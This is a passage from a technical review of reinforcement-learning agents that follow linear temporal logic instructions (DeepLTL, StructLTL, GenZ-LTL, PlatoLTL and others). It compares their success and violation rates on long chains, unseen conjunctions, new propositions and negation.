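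The two studies' results on the same formulas suggest that such loops are common. When Jackermeier and Abate let DeepLTL choose its actions at random from its learned probabilities, it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on their five LetterWorld formulas. Guo and colleagues tested deterministic agents on four of those formulas, and DeepLTL succeeded 81% to 91% of the time. They confirm that random choice raises DeepLTL's success rate, but it also raises the violation rate. They object to testing agents with random choice because an agent can satisfy formulas without avoid clauses just by wandering around.

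Tasks without an end are a good test of whether small errors add up, because the agent has to reach many targets while its list stays the same length. One of Guo and colleagues' tasks was to keep visiting blue and green while never touching yellow or magenta, for 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. GenZ-LTL averaged 55 rounds, or about 110 targets, and broke the formula in 7% of episodes. DeepLTL averaged 30 rounds and broke it in 39%. That works out at a violation for roughly every 1,500 targets for GenZ-LTL and every 120 for DeepLTL. At DeepLTL's rate, a chain of twelve targets would end in a violation about 9% of the time without any misreading of long lists. (The repeated loop may still be longer than the lists DeepLTL trained on, so the GRU could contribute to the error rate, but not in a way that worsens as the episode goes on.)

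The reliability of each step also depends on the robot. When Guo and colleagues replaced the simple ZoneEnv robot with a four-legged one and retrained both agents, DeepLTL's success rate on the shorter formulas fell from 91% to 9%, while GenZ-LTL's fell from 99% to 95%. DeepLTL never succeeded on the longer formulas, but their length alone does not explain this, because the agent also failed on most of the shorter ones.

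The most direct test of the encoder would be to cut DeepLTL's list after the second subgoal, so that the encoder never receives a longer list than it was trained on. If the GRU's handling of long lists is the problem, the agent should then do much better on chains of twelve. Guo and colleagues discuss limiting the list this way as a design, but object that the right length is hard to choose, since a long window brings back the huge number of possible lists and a short one loses most of the benefit of planning ahead.

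In the last task in the ZoneEnv-NM table, if the agent saw only two subgoals at a time, it would not see that purple comes before green until it had visited red and yellow. It would still have to guess at two of the three stages, so its expected success rate would rise only from 12.5% to 25%.

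## New combinations of known propositions

The long chains were difficult because of their number of steps, each of which required one colour. A single step can also be new to an agent if it combines several familiar requirements. In WarehouseEnv, an agent carries crates and vases between regions. Suppose it has learned to pick up a crate and to go to region B. The task F (crate ∧ region B) requires it to be in region B while carrying a crate.

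F (crate ∧ region B) requires both propositions to be true in the same time step, whereas F crate ∧ F region B lets the agent satisfy one and then the other. The "and" in the second formula joins parallel sequences, and conjuncts of that kind lowered LTL2Action's scores on avoidance tasks.

### Lists of truth assignments

DeepLTL describes a subgoal by listing the truth assignments that would achieve it and those the agent must avoid. A truth assignment is the set of propositions that are true at one moment. If n propositions can all be true together, there are 2ⁿ assignments, so four propositions a, b, c and d give 16. Jackermeier and colleagues give the example condition "a and not c". Since b and d can each be true or false, four assignments meet it: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. To learn from this list that only a and c matter, a network has to compare these four assignments with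 the twelve that are not listed.

The list also grows with propositions irrelevant to the task. With a fifth proposition in the environment, "a and not c" stands for eight assignments, and with ten propositions it stands for 256. Any set of assignments could be a subgoal, so the 16 assignments of four propositions allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets.

WarehouseEnv has five propositions but also has only 16 possible assignments, because the agent cannot be in two regions at once. The lists for some of its goals are below.

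| Goal | Number of assignments in the list |
|---|---|
| crate | 8 |
| region A | 4 |
| crate ∧ vase | 4 |
| crate ∧ region A | 2 |
| crate ∧ vase ∧ region A | 1 |

DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each assignment, adds up the vectors in the list and passes the sum through a small network. The single assignment in the last row also belongs to the lists in all the other rows, so an agent trained on goals with one or two propositions has often seen it. It has always seen it together with other assignments, because every list for such a goal has at least two members, so training adjusted its vector only as one term in a sum. Nothing in the network marks this assignment as the one shared by the lists for "crate", "vase" and "region A".

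This weakness does not show up in ZoneEnv, where zones never overlap and most goals are therefore lists with one item. On six finite-horizon tasks in ordinary ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 91% to 98% of episodes and StructLTL in 96% to 99%.

### StructLTL's encoder

StructLTL begins with the same automaton and lists, but then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to compress each list into the shortest Boolean formula that describes it. The formula is always in disjunctive normal form, meaning one or more clauses joined with "or", where each clause joins propositions or negated propositions with "and". The four assignments in the example become the single clause a ∧ ¬c.

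The formula only has to be right for assignments that can occur. In ZoneEnv, the program can therefore write "green" instead of "green and not blue". The algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the number of propositions, but in WarehouseEnv the algorithm took 3 milliseconds for tasks two steps deep and 13 milliseconds for tasks twelve steps deep.

When a goal contains "or", the program makes a separate list of subgoals for each alternative. The policy therefore only has to pursue one alternative at a time, though the conditions it must avoid can still contain "or". *SpecRLBench* includes tests of disjunctive goals.

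The encoder turns a formula into a vector z in stages that follow its structure:

$$z = f_\vee\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\wedge\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \Pi(e_{a_{ij}})\Big)\Big)$$

Each proposition a has a learned vector e of 16 numbers. Π multiplies this vector by a learned matrix if the proposition is negated and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For a ∧ ¬c, the encoder adds the vector of a to the transformed vector of c and passes the sum through a small network f_∧ to get the clause's vector. It then sums the vectors of all clauses, here just one, and passes the result through the network f_∨ to get the final output. The encoder does this separately for the condition to reach and the condition to avoid.

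This design has some logical properties before any training. Reordering the propositions in a clause does not change the sum of their vectors. "Crate" has the same vector in every formula, so training on one formula that mentions crates affects all the others that do. Adding "vase" to a clause adds the same 16 numbers to the sum, whatever else the clause contains.

But the design does not define "and", so the network f_∧ has to learn from rewards that a clause requires all its propositions and not just one. (*Skill Machines* defines "and" as the smaller of two value functions, so it does not have to learn this.) The sum of three proposition vectors may also lie outside the range of sums that f_∧ received in training, in which case its output depends on how the network extrapolates. The policy must still turn the resulting vector into actions, such as fetching the second object before going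 to the region.

### Three propositions after training on two

The usual training curriculum for WarehouseEnv includes conjunctions of up to three propositions, so success on the usual tasks does not show that an agent can handle unfamiliar conjunctions. To test this, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conjunctions of at most two propositions and then gave them six tasks that require three at once.

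Three of the tasks ask the agent to be in a given place while carrying both objects, as in F (crate ∧ vase ∧ region A). The other versions replace region A with region B or the door. The remaining three tasks also ask it to put both objects down there before it leaves:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\big(\text{vase} \wedge \text{crate} \wedge \text{region A} \wedge (\text{region A} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\neg\text{vase} \wedge \neg\text{crate} \wedge \text{region A}))\big)$$

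On three of the six tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in 4%, 11% and 12% of episodes. A variant of GenZ-LTL succeeded in 59%, 65% and 45%, and StructLTL in 96%, 89% and 77%.

DeepLTL does poorly here mostly because such goals are unfamiliar, since it does much better when its training includes them. Training for the February 2026 results included conjunctions of three propositions, and on the task of taking both objects to region B and putting them down, DeepLTL succeeded in 58% of episodes and StructLTL in 97%. DeepLTL's success rate had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between training runs, so some runs had evidently learned the task well. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, rebuilt six methods in one code base and tested five of them on a general set of warehouse tasks without deliberately holding out any combination. DeepLTL succeeded in 80% of episodes and StructLTL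 in 96%, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 65 to 92 points on the three held-out tasks.

DeepLTL and StructLTL share a curriculum and a learning algorithm but differ in how they encode each step and how they process the list of steps. Tasks that only require carrying both objects to a place have a single step, so how an agent processes the list should matter little, and the encoding of the step is the more likely cause of the gap.

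This explanation does not fully account for GenZ-LTL's results. The variant has no Boolean encoder and receives the current subgoal as a vector of zeros and ones, but it still succeeded about half the time, so some of the ability to combine propositions must come from elsewhere. GenZ-LTL also uses a different learning algorithm and samples training tasks differently, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the input.

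The three tasks that involve putting the objects down contain a second unfamiliar goal. Once the agent has brought both objects to region A, its next subgoal is region A ∧ ¬vase ∧ ¬crate. The curriculum includes conjunctions of propositions without negation and formulas like "crate and not vase", but no goals with two negations. StructLTL's 97% on the region B version is therefore some evidence that it can recombine what it has learned, even though its training included conjunctions of three propositions.

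None of the six formulas contains an avoid clause, and an agent could satisfy the three carrying tasks without reading the formula by picking up one object of each kind and then visiting every region. DeepLTL's low scores show that agents do not always learn this strategy, but StructLTL may still have learned it. A matching set of tasks such as F (crate ∧ ¬vase ∧ region A) would test for this, because an agent using the strategy would fail them.

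The test also leaves open the question about the crate and region B, because training included conjunctions of two propositions. The agents had already practised being in a place while carrying something, and only the addition of a third proposition was new. A stricter test, similar to Lake and Baroni's with "jump", would include "crate" by itself in training but hold out every conjunction that mentions it.

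### Other encoders in the same agent

Jackermeier and colleagues also replaced StructLTL's formula encoder with each of two less specialized networks, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. A GRU that processed the formula as a string of symbols had some success but did not learn useful representations once the curriculum moved on to more complex formulas. A graph network applied to the formula's syntax tree learned quickly at first and then became unstable. StructLTL's own encoder reached high success rates.

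These comparisons used ten training runs per version and the usual WarehouseEnv tasks with an end. The encoder made training more reliable, but the comparisons do not test whether it also explains the results on unseen conjunctions. Repeating the test on conjunctions of three with the GRU and the graph network would show whether it does.

The comparison of attention with a GRU for reading the list of steps used ZoneEnv-NM, where no two propositions are ever true together, so it did not test how well either one handles conjunctions.

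### The graph-network version

The graph network had done well in an earlier version of the same work, which Jackermeier and colleagues described in December 2025. Their agent also received sequences of Boolean formulas, but it encoded each formula with a graph network and read the sequence with a GRU. They tested it in ChessWorld, where the agent is a white king on an 8 × 8 board with five black pieces. A proposition such as "queen" is true on the queen's square and on every square it attacks. Several pieces can attack the same square, and 12 combinations of pieces occur on the board.

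To find a short formula for a list of assignments, the December version tried templates in order, from simple ones such as "a or b" to more complicated ones, and took the first formula that matched. It used this approximation because finding the shortest formula is intractable in general. The 2026 version replaced the templates with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

| ChessWorld tasks | DeepLTL | Transformer on lists | Graph network on formulas |
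|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid three pieces, reach a square attacked by two particular pieces | 69% | 52% | 83% |
| Avoid all five pieces, then reach a square attacked by two particular pieces | 67% | 42% | 74% |
| Reach one piece and then stay in its range for ever | 40% | 43% | 86% |

These tasks are among the hardest in the set. On the easier ones, the graph network and DeepLTL scored within about three percentage points of each other. The transformer, a more powerful network that processes the same lists of assignments as DeepLTL, did worse than DeepLTL on every group of tasks with an end. In this environment, at least, using a more powerful network to process the lists did not make up for the lack of a formula.

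The results in the last row come from very few training runs. DeepLTL's average of 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points across five runs, which is what two perfect runs and three complete failures would give. The graph network's average of 86% has a standard deviation of 28 points, which would fit four perfect runs and one poor one. In the second row, the seven-point gap is no larger than the spread between runs.

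The December paper argued that a policy that has learned to achieve a and b separately can achieve both by using what it has learned about "and". But its training curriculum included conjunctions such as "bishop and queen", and it did not test whether a policy trained without conjunctions could follow them.

It is hard to tell why the graph network did well in 2025 and became unstable in 2026. The later network used vectors of 16 numbers instead of 32, worked with attention instead of a GRU, and controlled an agent that moved continuously and handled objects. The published results do not compare the two encoders on the chessboard.

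### The list of possible assignments

The evidence that an agent can act on unseen conjunctions comes from six formulas in one environment, a warehouse with only five propositions. The result also depends on the designer's list of the assignments that can occur. This list is easy to write for the warehouse, but an error in it could change the meaning of a task. Suppose that regions A and B overlapped slightly and the designer left this out. The program would then shorten the goal "region A and not region B" to "region A", because the two are equivalent in every listed case. The policy might head for the overlap, where the automaton would not register any progress because it still uses the full condition.

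Even when a formula is short, the agent still has to learn to recognize each proposition. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated robot arm with increasing numbers of propositions and tested them all on the same tasks. With up to nine propositions, StructLTL did better than the other methods that use the full observation, but its success rate dropped sharply beyond that. They attribute the drop mainly to the difficulty of linking each proposition to its own features as the observation grows more complex.

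## Propositions and objects never seen in training

The simulated robot arm in Jackermeier and colleagues' experiments had trouble with more than nine propositions, even though it had trained on all of them. Propositions never seen in training are a different problem, because most formula-following agents cannot take them as input.

Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate their setting with a smart home. Before training, the user and the agent agree on a vocabulary of events, such as opening the living room window, turning off the stove and entering the living room. If the user later buys a dishwasher and wants the agent to stay out of the kitchen until the dishwasher has finished, LTL can express the instruction, but the agent fails because its network has no input that represents the dishwasher.

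In LTL2Action, a new proposition would occupy an input slot that was always 0 in training. DeepLTL learns a vector for each truth assignment and StructLTL learns one for each proposition, so the vector for a new one would start with arbitrary values. SemLTL's input includes values for every proposition and every pair of propositions, so a new proposition would change the length of the input. *Skill Machines* would need to learn another value function for it.

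The observation causes a similar difficulty. The robot in ZoneEnv has separate lidar readings for each colour, so orange zones would need their own. As Guo and colleagues point out, a robot with only blue sensors cannot learn to find green zones that appear in random places. The labelling function also needs a detector for the new proposition, or nobody can tell whether the robot has satisfied the formula. Most researchers who study unseen propositions assume that the detector and the sensor readings exist, and look for a way to tell the policy which readings matter.

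### Showing the agent its target

One solution is to put the target into the observation, in the same form as the objects on the map. The agent can then look for whatever matches the target, including objects it never saw in training. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli took this approach in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (2021), a follow-up to their 2020 study, using a network that forms a "latent goal", an internal representation of what the agent should currently pursue.

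An agent can earn a high reward on unseen objects without matching them to the instruction, as León and colleagues found in 2020 with their deceptive instructions. The approach also suits only propositions that a picture can represent, such as those about a new tool. It is unclear what picture would represent "the robot is moving slowly".

### Removing the proposition's identity

GenZ-LTL, the agent that receives only the current subgoal, does not need to learn what a new colour means, because its policy's input does not identify colours. For any one subgoal, it matters only whether the robot should reach a zone, avoid it or ignore it. Guo and colleagues call this method subgoal-induced observation reduction.

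Suppose the subgoal is "reach green, avoid yellow and magenta", and along one lidar beam the nearest green zone is 3 metres away, yellow 4, magenta 1.5 and blue 0.8. A program reduces these four readings to a "reach" distance of 3 and an "avoid" distance of 1.5, the smaller of the two forbidden distances. It discards the blue reading. The program does this for every beam, and the policy receives the resulting "reach" and "avoid" distances along with information about the robot itself, such as its speed. The policy needs no separate encoding of the subgoal because these distances already express it. In LetterWorld, the program similarly marks each grid square as "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

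If the subgoal becomes "reach orange, avoid teal and lime" and the zones are in the same places, the policy receives the same numbers.

Guo and colleagues designed the reduction mainly to keep the input small. Without it, a subgoal would need one bit for each proposition to reach and one for each truth assignment to avoid, or 4 + 2⁴ = 20 bits for four propositions and 10 + 2¹⁰ = 1,034 for ten. They also built a version of GenZ-LTL without the reduction and tested both versions on maps with one zone per colour and the forbidden zone placed between the robot and its goal. The reduction improved performance even though all the colours had appeared in training.

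### Ten colours instead of four

Guo and colleagues then extended ZoneEnv from four colours to six, eight and ten by adding red, cyan, orange, purple, teal and lime. Each test formula had three targets and forbade two colours on the way to each of them. One of the formulas for six colours is

$$\neg(\text{yellow} \vee \text{cyan}) \;\mathsf{U}\; \big(\text{red} \wedge (\neg(\text{green} \vee \text{blue}) \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{magenta} \wedge (\neg(\text{red} \vee \text{yellow}) \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{green})))\big)$$

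| Colours in the environment | Success | Violation | Neither | Steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 307 |
| 6 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 315 |
| 8 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 313 |
| 10 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 323 |

The success rates vary by 2 or 3 percentage points between training runs, so the table shows at most a small decline. Guo and colleagues call the added colours unseen and describe the result as zero-shot generalisation, which implies that the agent trained only on the four standard colours, but they do not list the training colours for this test. An agent that could not recognise new colours would have failed most episodes of the formula above, because the formula's first target is red.

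But little in the policy's input is new, because the program has already translated red into "reach" and cyan into "avoid" and dropped the colours that the current subgoal does not mention. The near-constant success rate mainly confirms that the translation works as designed. The network only has to reach one set of zones while avoiding another, which it was trained to do throughout.

Guo and colleagues report no scores for the other methods in this test. They argue that even replacing blue with red in a formula would make those methods fail, because they encode each proposition separately. Given how the other agents receive the formula, this is a good reason to expect failure.

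In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used familiar colours but varied the size of the zones from 0.5 to 1.5 times the usual size, and the number of zones per colour from one to five. They added zones only in colours that the robot had to avoid, because extra zones in a target colour would have made the task easier. Every method did worse as the zones grew larger or more numerous, but GenZ-LTL kept the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate. Large forbidden zones are hard to drive around even for a robot trained with them, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the unfamiliar size itself.

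### Where the reduction does not apply

The reduction assumes that a program can split the observation into a part unrelated to any proposition and a separate part for each proposition. The parts for the propositions must come from the same type of sensor, up to a simple change such as a rotation of the lidar, and there must be a sensible way to merge them.

Merging the readings for different colours is easy for "avoid yellow or magenta", because only the nearer zone matters. It is harder for "reach blue and green at once", because a beam that meets a blue zone after 2 metres and a green zone after 5 doesn't show whether the two overlap further on. In a ZoneEnv variant with overlapping zones, GenZ-LTL still did better than DeepLTL on four formulas with such goals, but its policy had to learn from experience where two colours might overlap.

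The assumptions do not hold for a robot arm. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that receives a table with the identity and location of every object. A program could split this table into one row per object, but it is much less clear how it could merge the rows into a single "reach" observation for a goal such as holding the red cube in a certain place. Holding a cube is a relation between the cube and the gripper, and no location in the room corresponds to it.

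Guo and colleagues suggest extending the method to cars by adding a perception module. The module would divide camera and lidar data into regions, and the program would mark other cars and pedestrians as "avoid" and the current lane as "reach". The module, rather than the policy, would have to handle new propositions, because it would need to recognise an unfamiliar kind of obstacle before the policy could steer around it.

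### Propositions built from parameters

A more general remedy is to describe each proposition by features that old and new propositions share. Vaezipoor and colleagues tried this only in preliminary experiments. PlatoLTL develops the idea with predicates, which are statements with blanks to fill in. For example, pos(x, y, z) means that the gripper is at those coordinates, and has(obj) means that the robot is holding that object. Filling in the blanks gives a proposition, such as pos(0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The predicates are fixed before training, but each formula can contain its own propositions.

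PlatoLTL is an addition to existing agents, and Cloete and colleagues mostly used it with StructLTL. Where StructLTL looks up a learned vector for each proposition, PlatoLTL computes the vector from the parameters with a small network:

$$\phi\big(\mathsf{f}(x_{\mathsf{f}})\big) = \phi_{\mathsf{f}}(x_{\mathsf{f}})$$

Here f is a predicate, $x_{\mathsf{f}}$ its parameters, and $\phi_{\mathsf{f}}$ the network for that predicate. Nearby positions will usually get similar vectors, so training at one position helps at its neighbours. The rest of StructLTL stays the same, including how it combines propositions with "and" and "or".

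Cloete and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The first divides the range of each parameter into bins and treats every bin as a separate proposition. The number of bins grows quickly, since ten per axis gives 1,000 positions in a room, and the agent has to learn a vector for each from scratch. The second adds the parameters to the observation, so the policy has to work out which numbers belong to which part of the formula. The third, SIAMS, uses the parameters to adjust how the network processes the observation, and has the same difficulty when several propositions matter at once.

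The four test environments extend the usual ones. In Go1RGBZoneEnv, a four-legged robot walks between coloured zones. A colour is now a set of red, green and blue values, and each lidar beam returns the distance and colour of the nearest zone. In FalloutWorld, an agent on a grid has to reach given coordinates inside a field of radiation. X2DronesEnv has two drones that fly to positions in space, and FrankaCubesEnv has an arm that picks up coloured cubes and moves them to given positions and orientations. The results cover ten training runs and, for each formula, 512 test episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

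| Environment | Success with the embedding alone | Success with the embedding and shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Go1RGBZoneEnv | 94.9–99.7% | Little or no further gain |
| FalloutWorld | 85.5–99.9% | Little or no further gain |
| X2DronesEnv | Rising, but far from its final level when training ended | 84.4–96.2% |
| FrankaCubesEnv | Near zero | 75.7–97.1% |

The alternatives generally did much worse than the embedding in the first two environments. The bins came closest in FalloutWorld, where each bin is exactly one square of the grid. Go1RGBZoneEnv gives the clearest evidence for the embedding, because the colours vary continuously and shaped rewards made almost no difference there.

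### The part due to shaped rewards

The rise from near zero to 75.7–97.1% with the robot arm has a different cause. The agent normally receives a reward only when it completes or violates the whole task. An arm that moves at random almost never picks up the correct cube and brings it to a given position and orientation, so it has almost nothing to learn from, however well its network represents the goal.

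Cloete and colleagues therefore added a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal. For each predicate, the designer supplies a rough measure of closeness, such as the distance between the gripper and the cube. A program converts the measure to a scale from −1 to 1 and combines the results into one score Φ, which rises as the agent approaches what it should reach and falls as it approaches what it should avoid. The extra reward at each step is

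$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ is the discount factor and $s_t$ is the state at time t, including the progress made on the formula. When these rewards are added up over an episode with the usual discounting, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the first, −Φ(s₀). (The last one vanishes because Cloete and colleagues set Φ to 0 at the end of every episode.) Since the agent's actions do not affect the first score, the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. The best policy is still the best for StructLTL's discounted reward, though not necessarily for the chance of success.

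Goals that join conditions with "and" needed special treatment. For a task such as holding a cube at a certain position, the simplest score is the lower of two closeness measures, one for each condition. This draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target position, where it meets neither condition. The designer therefore marks "holding" as persistent, because the cube stays in the gripper as it moves. The score then rewards the agent for first grasping the cube and then moving to the position.

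In the main comparison, only the agent with the embedding received shaped rewards. The results show that the embedding needed shaping to succeed with the arm, but an agent with bins and shaped rewards might also have learned the tasks. Testing that combination in FrankaCubesEnv would show whether the embedding was necessary too.

### How new a new parameter is

An agent trained on colours drawn from a continuous range may well not have seen the exact shade of orange in a formula, but it has probably practised with similar shades, so it only has to interpolate. A stricter test would exclude a whole region from training, such as every shade of orange or one corner of the room, and then ask for targets inside it. The main results do not include such a test. In FalloutWorld, whose coordinates are the squares of a grid, even the exact propositions may have appeared in training.

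The truth of a proposition must also depend on its parameters in a regular way; otherwise, Cloete and colleagues expect no benefit. If the objects in a warehouse had arbitrary serial numbers, a network trained on objects 1 to 6 could not infer from the number what object 7 looks like. Colours and positions work as parameters because similar numbers describe similar colours or nearby positions.

Every parameter must also have a fixed value within a formula. A user can ask the robot to reach a particular shade, but cannot require that whenever it enters a zone of any colour, it later enters one with the red and blue values swapped. That requirement covers all colours at once, so it needs first-order LTL. PlatoLTL excludes this logic because no algorithm can decide every question about its formulas, and they cannot always be translated into finite automata.

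### New kinds of event

GenZ-LTL and PlatoLTL are designed for new propositions of a kind seen in training, such as another colour or position, and neither method handles other kinds. Guo and colleagues describe propositions that require a type of observation absent from training, such as speed or heading, as an open challenge. In PlatoLTL, a new predicate would have an untrained network, and it would also need its own detector and, for shaped rewards, its own measure of closeness.

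Even a good description of a new event would not always be enough, because the agent may never have learned the necessary behaviour. A robot that has only driven to coloured zones does not know how to open a window. Other events require no new skill. The ZoneEnv robot already sometimes faces north or drives slowly, so "facing north" would be a fair test of whether an agent can understand a new kind of proposition without learning a new movement. For comparison, researchers could train a second agent on that proposition too.

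## Negation and avoid clauses that agents ignore

Most agents see the operator "not" in training, but an agent can earn a high reward without learning what it means. Suppose the instruction is "get something other than iron" and the map contains five different objects, one of which is iron. Four of them satisfy the instruction, so an agent that always walks to the nearest object will be right about 80% of the time. It will also finish quickly, which most reward schemes favour.

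### Binary choice maps

The binary choice maps of León and colleagues, which contain two objects, can also expose agents like this. If the objects are iron and gold, "get something other than iron" means going to gold. The instruction is reliable if gold gives the reward and deceptive if iron does. An agent that follows the instruction goes to gold in both cases and scores high only when the instruction is reliable. An agent that ignores only the negation would go to iron and score higher when the instruction is deceptive.

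The scores below are for negated instructions about unseen objects, averaged over 500 maps and five training runs and scaled so that an agent moving at random scores 1. The networks differ only in their convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters. León and colleagues look for a reliable score at least about twice the deceptive one.

| Environment and network | 6 training objects: reliable | 6 objects: deceptive | 20 objects: reliable | 20 objects: deceptive |
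|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like grid, Atari network | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Minecraft-like grid, ResNet | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Minecraft-like grid, aligned network | 2.20 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.14 |
| Minecraft-like grid, aligned, untrained filters | 2.23 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, Atari network | 2.83 | 0.44 | 2.77 | 0.34 |
| MiniGrid, ResNet | 3.02 | 2.97 | 5.05 | 0.20 |
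| MiniGrid, aligned network | 2.01 | 0.41 | 5.03 | 0.16 |
| MiniGrid, aligned, untrained filters | 1.61 | 0.75 | 2.16 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the Atari network earned nearly four times the reward of a random agent while ignoring the instruction. The aligned network, whose filters fit the squares of the grid, earned less than the Atari network when instructions were reliable, but five times its own reward when they were deceptive. On ordinary maps with unseen objects, the aligned network had the lowest average reward of the four (1.8, compared with 2.87 for the Atari network), so ranking by reward would have put the agent that followed instructions last.

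The number of steps agents took was just as misleading. León and colleagues also tested the agents trained on six objects on longer instructions, such as "get something different from grass, then grass, then use the workbench or the toolshed". The agent with the Atari network took 26 steps per instruction, the one with the aligned network took 49, and a random agent took about 110.

### Six training objects or a hundred

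These results conflict with an earlier study of negation, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2020). According to León and colleagues, agents in that study could generalise positive commands after about six training instructions but needed about 100 for negated ones. With 40 negated instructions, the study's ResNet, a common design for image recognition, did barely better than chance on new ones.

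León and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A network that trains for too long can learn to treat "not copper" as a single word for all the training objects except copper. This works perfectly on the training objects but doesn't cover objects the network has never seen. They suggest using a validation set and a network whose shape fits the grid.

The first remedy is to fit the network's filters to each square of the grid. In the Minecraft-like grid, each square is an image of 9 × 9 values. A network is weakly aligned if its filter size and the distance the filters move at each step both divide the size of the square. It is strongly aligned if its output also has exactly one cell per square. The "aligned" networks in the table are strongly aligned.

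For the second remedy, León and colleagues set aside some objects as a validation set, tested the network on them during training and kept the version that did best. They tried this on a ResNet with 20 training objects in the Minecraft-like grid. With negated instructions, using the validation set raised the score from 1.18 to 3.09 when the instructions were reliable and lowered it from 1.61 to 1.26 when they were deceptive. Scores with positive instructions changed less, rising from 3.08 to 3.30 with reliable instructions and falling from 1.34 to 1.10 with deceptive ones.

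The table allows a partial test of both remedies. Validation is not enough, since every network in the table had it and three of the eight network–environment pairs still ignored negation after training on six objects. The shape of the network predicts these failures fairly well. All four strongly aligned networks met the factor-of-two standard, as did one of the two weakly aligned ones, while both unaligned networks failed. The aligned networks passed even when their filters kept their random starting values, so the benefit does not depend on training the filters.

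But alignment is not required, since the unaligned ResNet in MiniGrid followed negation very well after training on 20 objects. Several differences between the two environments could explain why the Atari network behaved differently in them. MiniGrid's squares have 8 × 8 values, which suit that network's filters, but MiniGrid also gives the instruction through a separate input instead of drawing it into the image. MiniGrid agents also trained on positive instructions about every object, including the test objects, so only the combination with "not" was new. Redrawing the Minecraft-like grid with 8 × 8 squares would isolate the effect of shape.

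The evidence for validation comes from one network in one environment. León and colleagues say the ResNet without validation does the opposite of what negated instructions require, but the gap between 1.18 and 1.61 is smaller than either score's standard deviation, and both scores are close to random play. They also report the standard deviation of the validated score, 3.09, as 1.73 in one table and 0.49 in another. If the larger one is correct, some of the five runs may still have ignored negation.

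The comparison between 6 and 100 instructions also needs careful interpretation. With six training objects, the agents received 42 different instructions: 6 positive, 6 negated and 30 that offered a choice of two objects. León and colleagues also put the negation symbol after the object to make training easier. When the symbol came first, agents tended to learn only the positive tasks initially and could fail to progress beyond them.

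Negation in this study also differs from an avoid clause. "Something other than iron" is satisfied as soon as the agent reaches another object, even if it walked over iron on the way. Walking over iron gives a reward of −1, but the agent can still complete the task. An avoid clause such as ¬iron U gold ("not iron until gold") forbids walking over iron before reaching gold. Binary choice maps therefore test whether "not" affects which object the agent chooses, but not whether the agent can avoid an object on the way there.

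### How often agents break avoid clauses

Jackermeier and Abate report success rates for DeepLTL but no violation rates, and the main results for StructLTL are also success rates. Guo and colleagues report the most detailed violation figures among these papers, covering GenZ-LTL and four other methods.

Average violation rates hide part of the problem, because no action can violate seven of the 16 finite-horizon tasks. If an avoid clause is inside an "eventually", as in F (a ∧ (¬b U c)), an agent that touches b too early can return to a and try again. DeepLTL's violation rate averaged 3% on the four longer ZoneEnv formulas, but it was 12% on the only one that can be violated and 0% on the other three.

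The table below covers eight of the nine breakable formulas, omitting one that an agent can satisfy by going straight to yellow. It also omits GCRL-LTL, whose published rates reach 15% on LetterWorld formulas that cannot be broken, so those rates must include something other than violations. The "blind agent" column gives an estimate for an agent that takes the shortest route to its first target and ignores the forbidden letters. The estimate is calculated from the number of squares at each distance on the grid, whose edges wrap around.

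| Environment and first avoid clause | Blind agent | LTL2Action | Yalcinkaya and colleagues' agent | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: no f until d | 7% | 14% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| LetterWorld: no a until b | 7% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| LetterWorld: no f or g until a | 14% | 47% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| LetterWorld: no j, b or d until a | 21% | 33% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| ZoneEnv: no blue until green | – | 18% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
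| ZoneEnv: no green until blue or magenta | – | 8% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| ZoneEnv: no magenta or yellow until blue, two targets | – | 38% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| ZoneEnv: no magenta or yellow until blue, four targets | – | 49% | 2% | 12% | 1% |

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL respond to avoid clauses in LetterWorld, since they break them far less often than a blind agent would. The agent of Yalcinkaya and colleagues, which receives automata, breaks them about as often as the blind agent. It may still respond to the clauses, because it takes about twice as many steps as DeepLTL to finish these tasks and so has more chances to step on a forbidden letter. An agent can also have a low violation rate because it makes little progress. In the last row, the same agent broke the formula in 2% of episodes but succeeded in 62%, compared with 97% for GenZ-LTL.

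Endless tasks test avoid clauses more strictly, because the agent must obey the clause forever and cannot undo a violation. Guo and colleagues ran these episodes for ten times the usual length. In LetterWorld, violation rates across three tasks were 0% for GenZ-LTL, 4% to 9% for DeepLTL and 18% to 30% for GCRL-LTL. In ZoneEnv, on a task that required visiting three colours repeatedly and never touching magenta, the rates were 3% for GenZ-LTL, 38% for DeepLTL and 40% for GCRL-LTL.

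Agents can also violate a formula because they chose the wrong target. Jackermeier and Abate built a ZoneEnv layout for the formula

$$(\neg\text{blue} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{green} \vee \text{yellow})) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{magenta}$$

in which yellow is a much safer first target than green. GCRL-LTL, which ignores avoid clauses when it picks a path through the automaton, headed for green and succeeded in 9% of episodes. LTL2Action succeeded in 50% and DeepLTL in 80%. An agent can therefore be good at steering around zones and still fail because an earlier planning step ignored the avoid clause.

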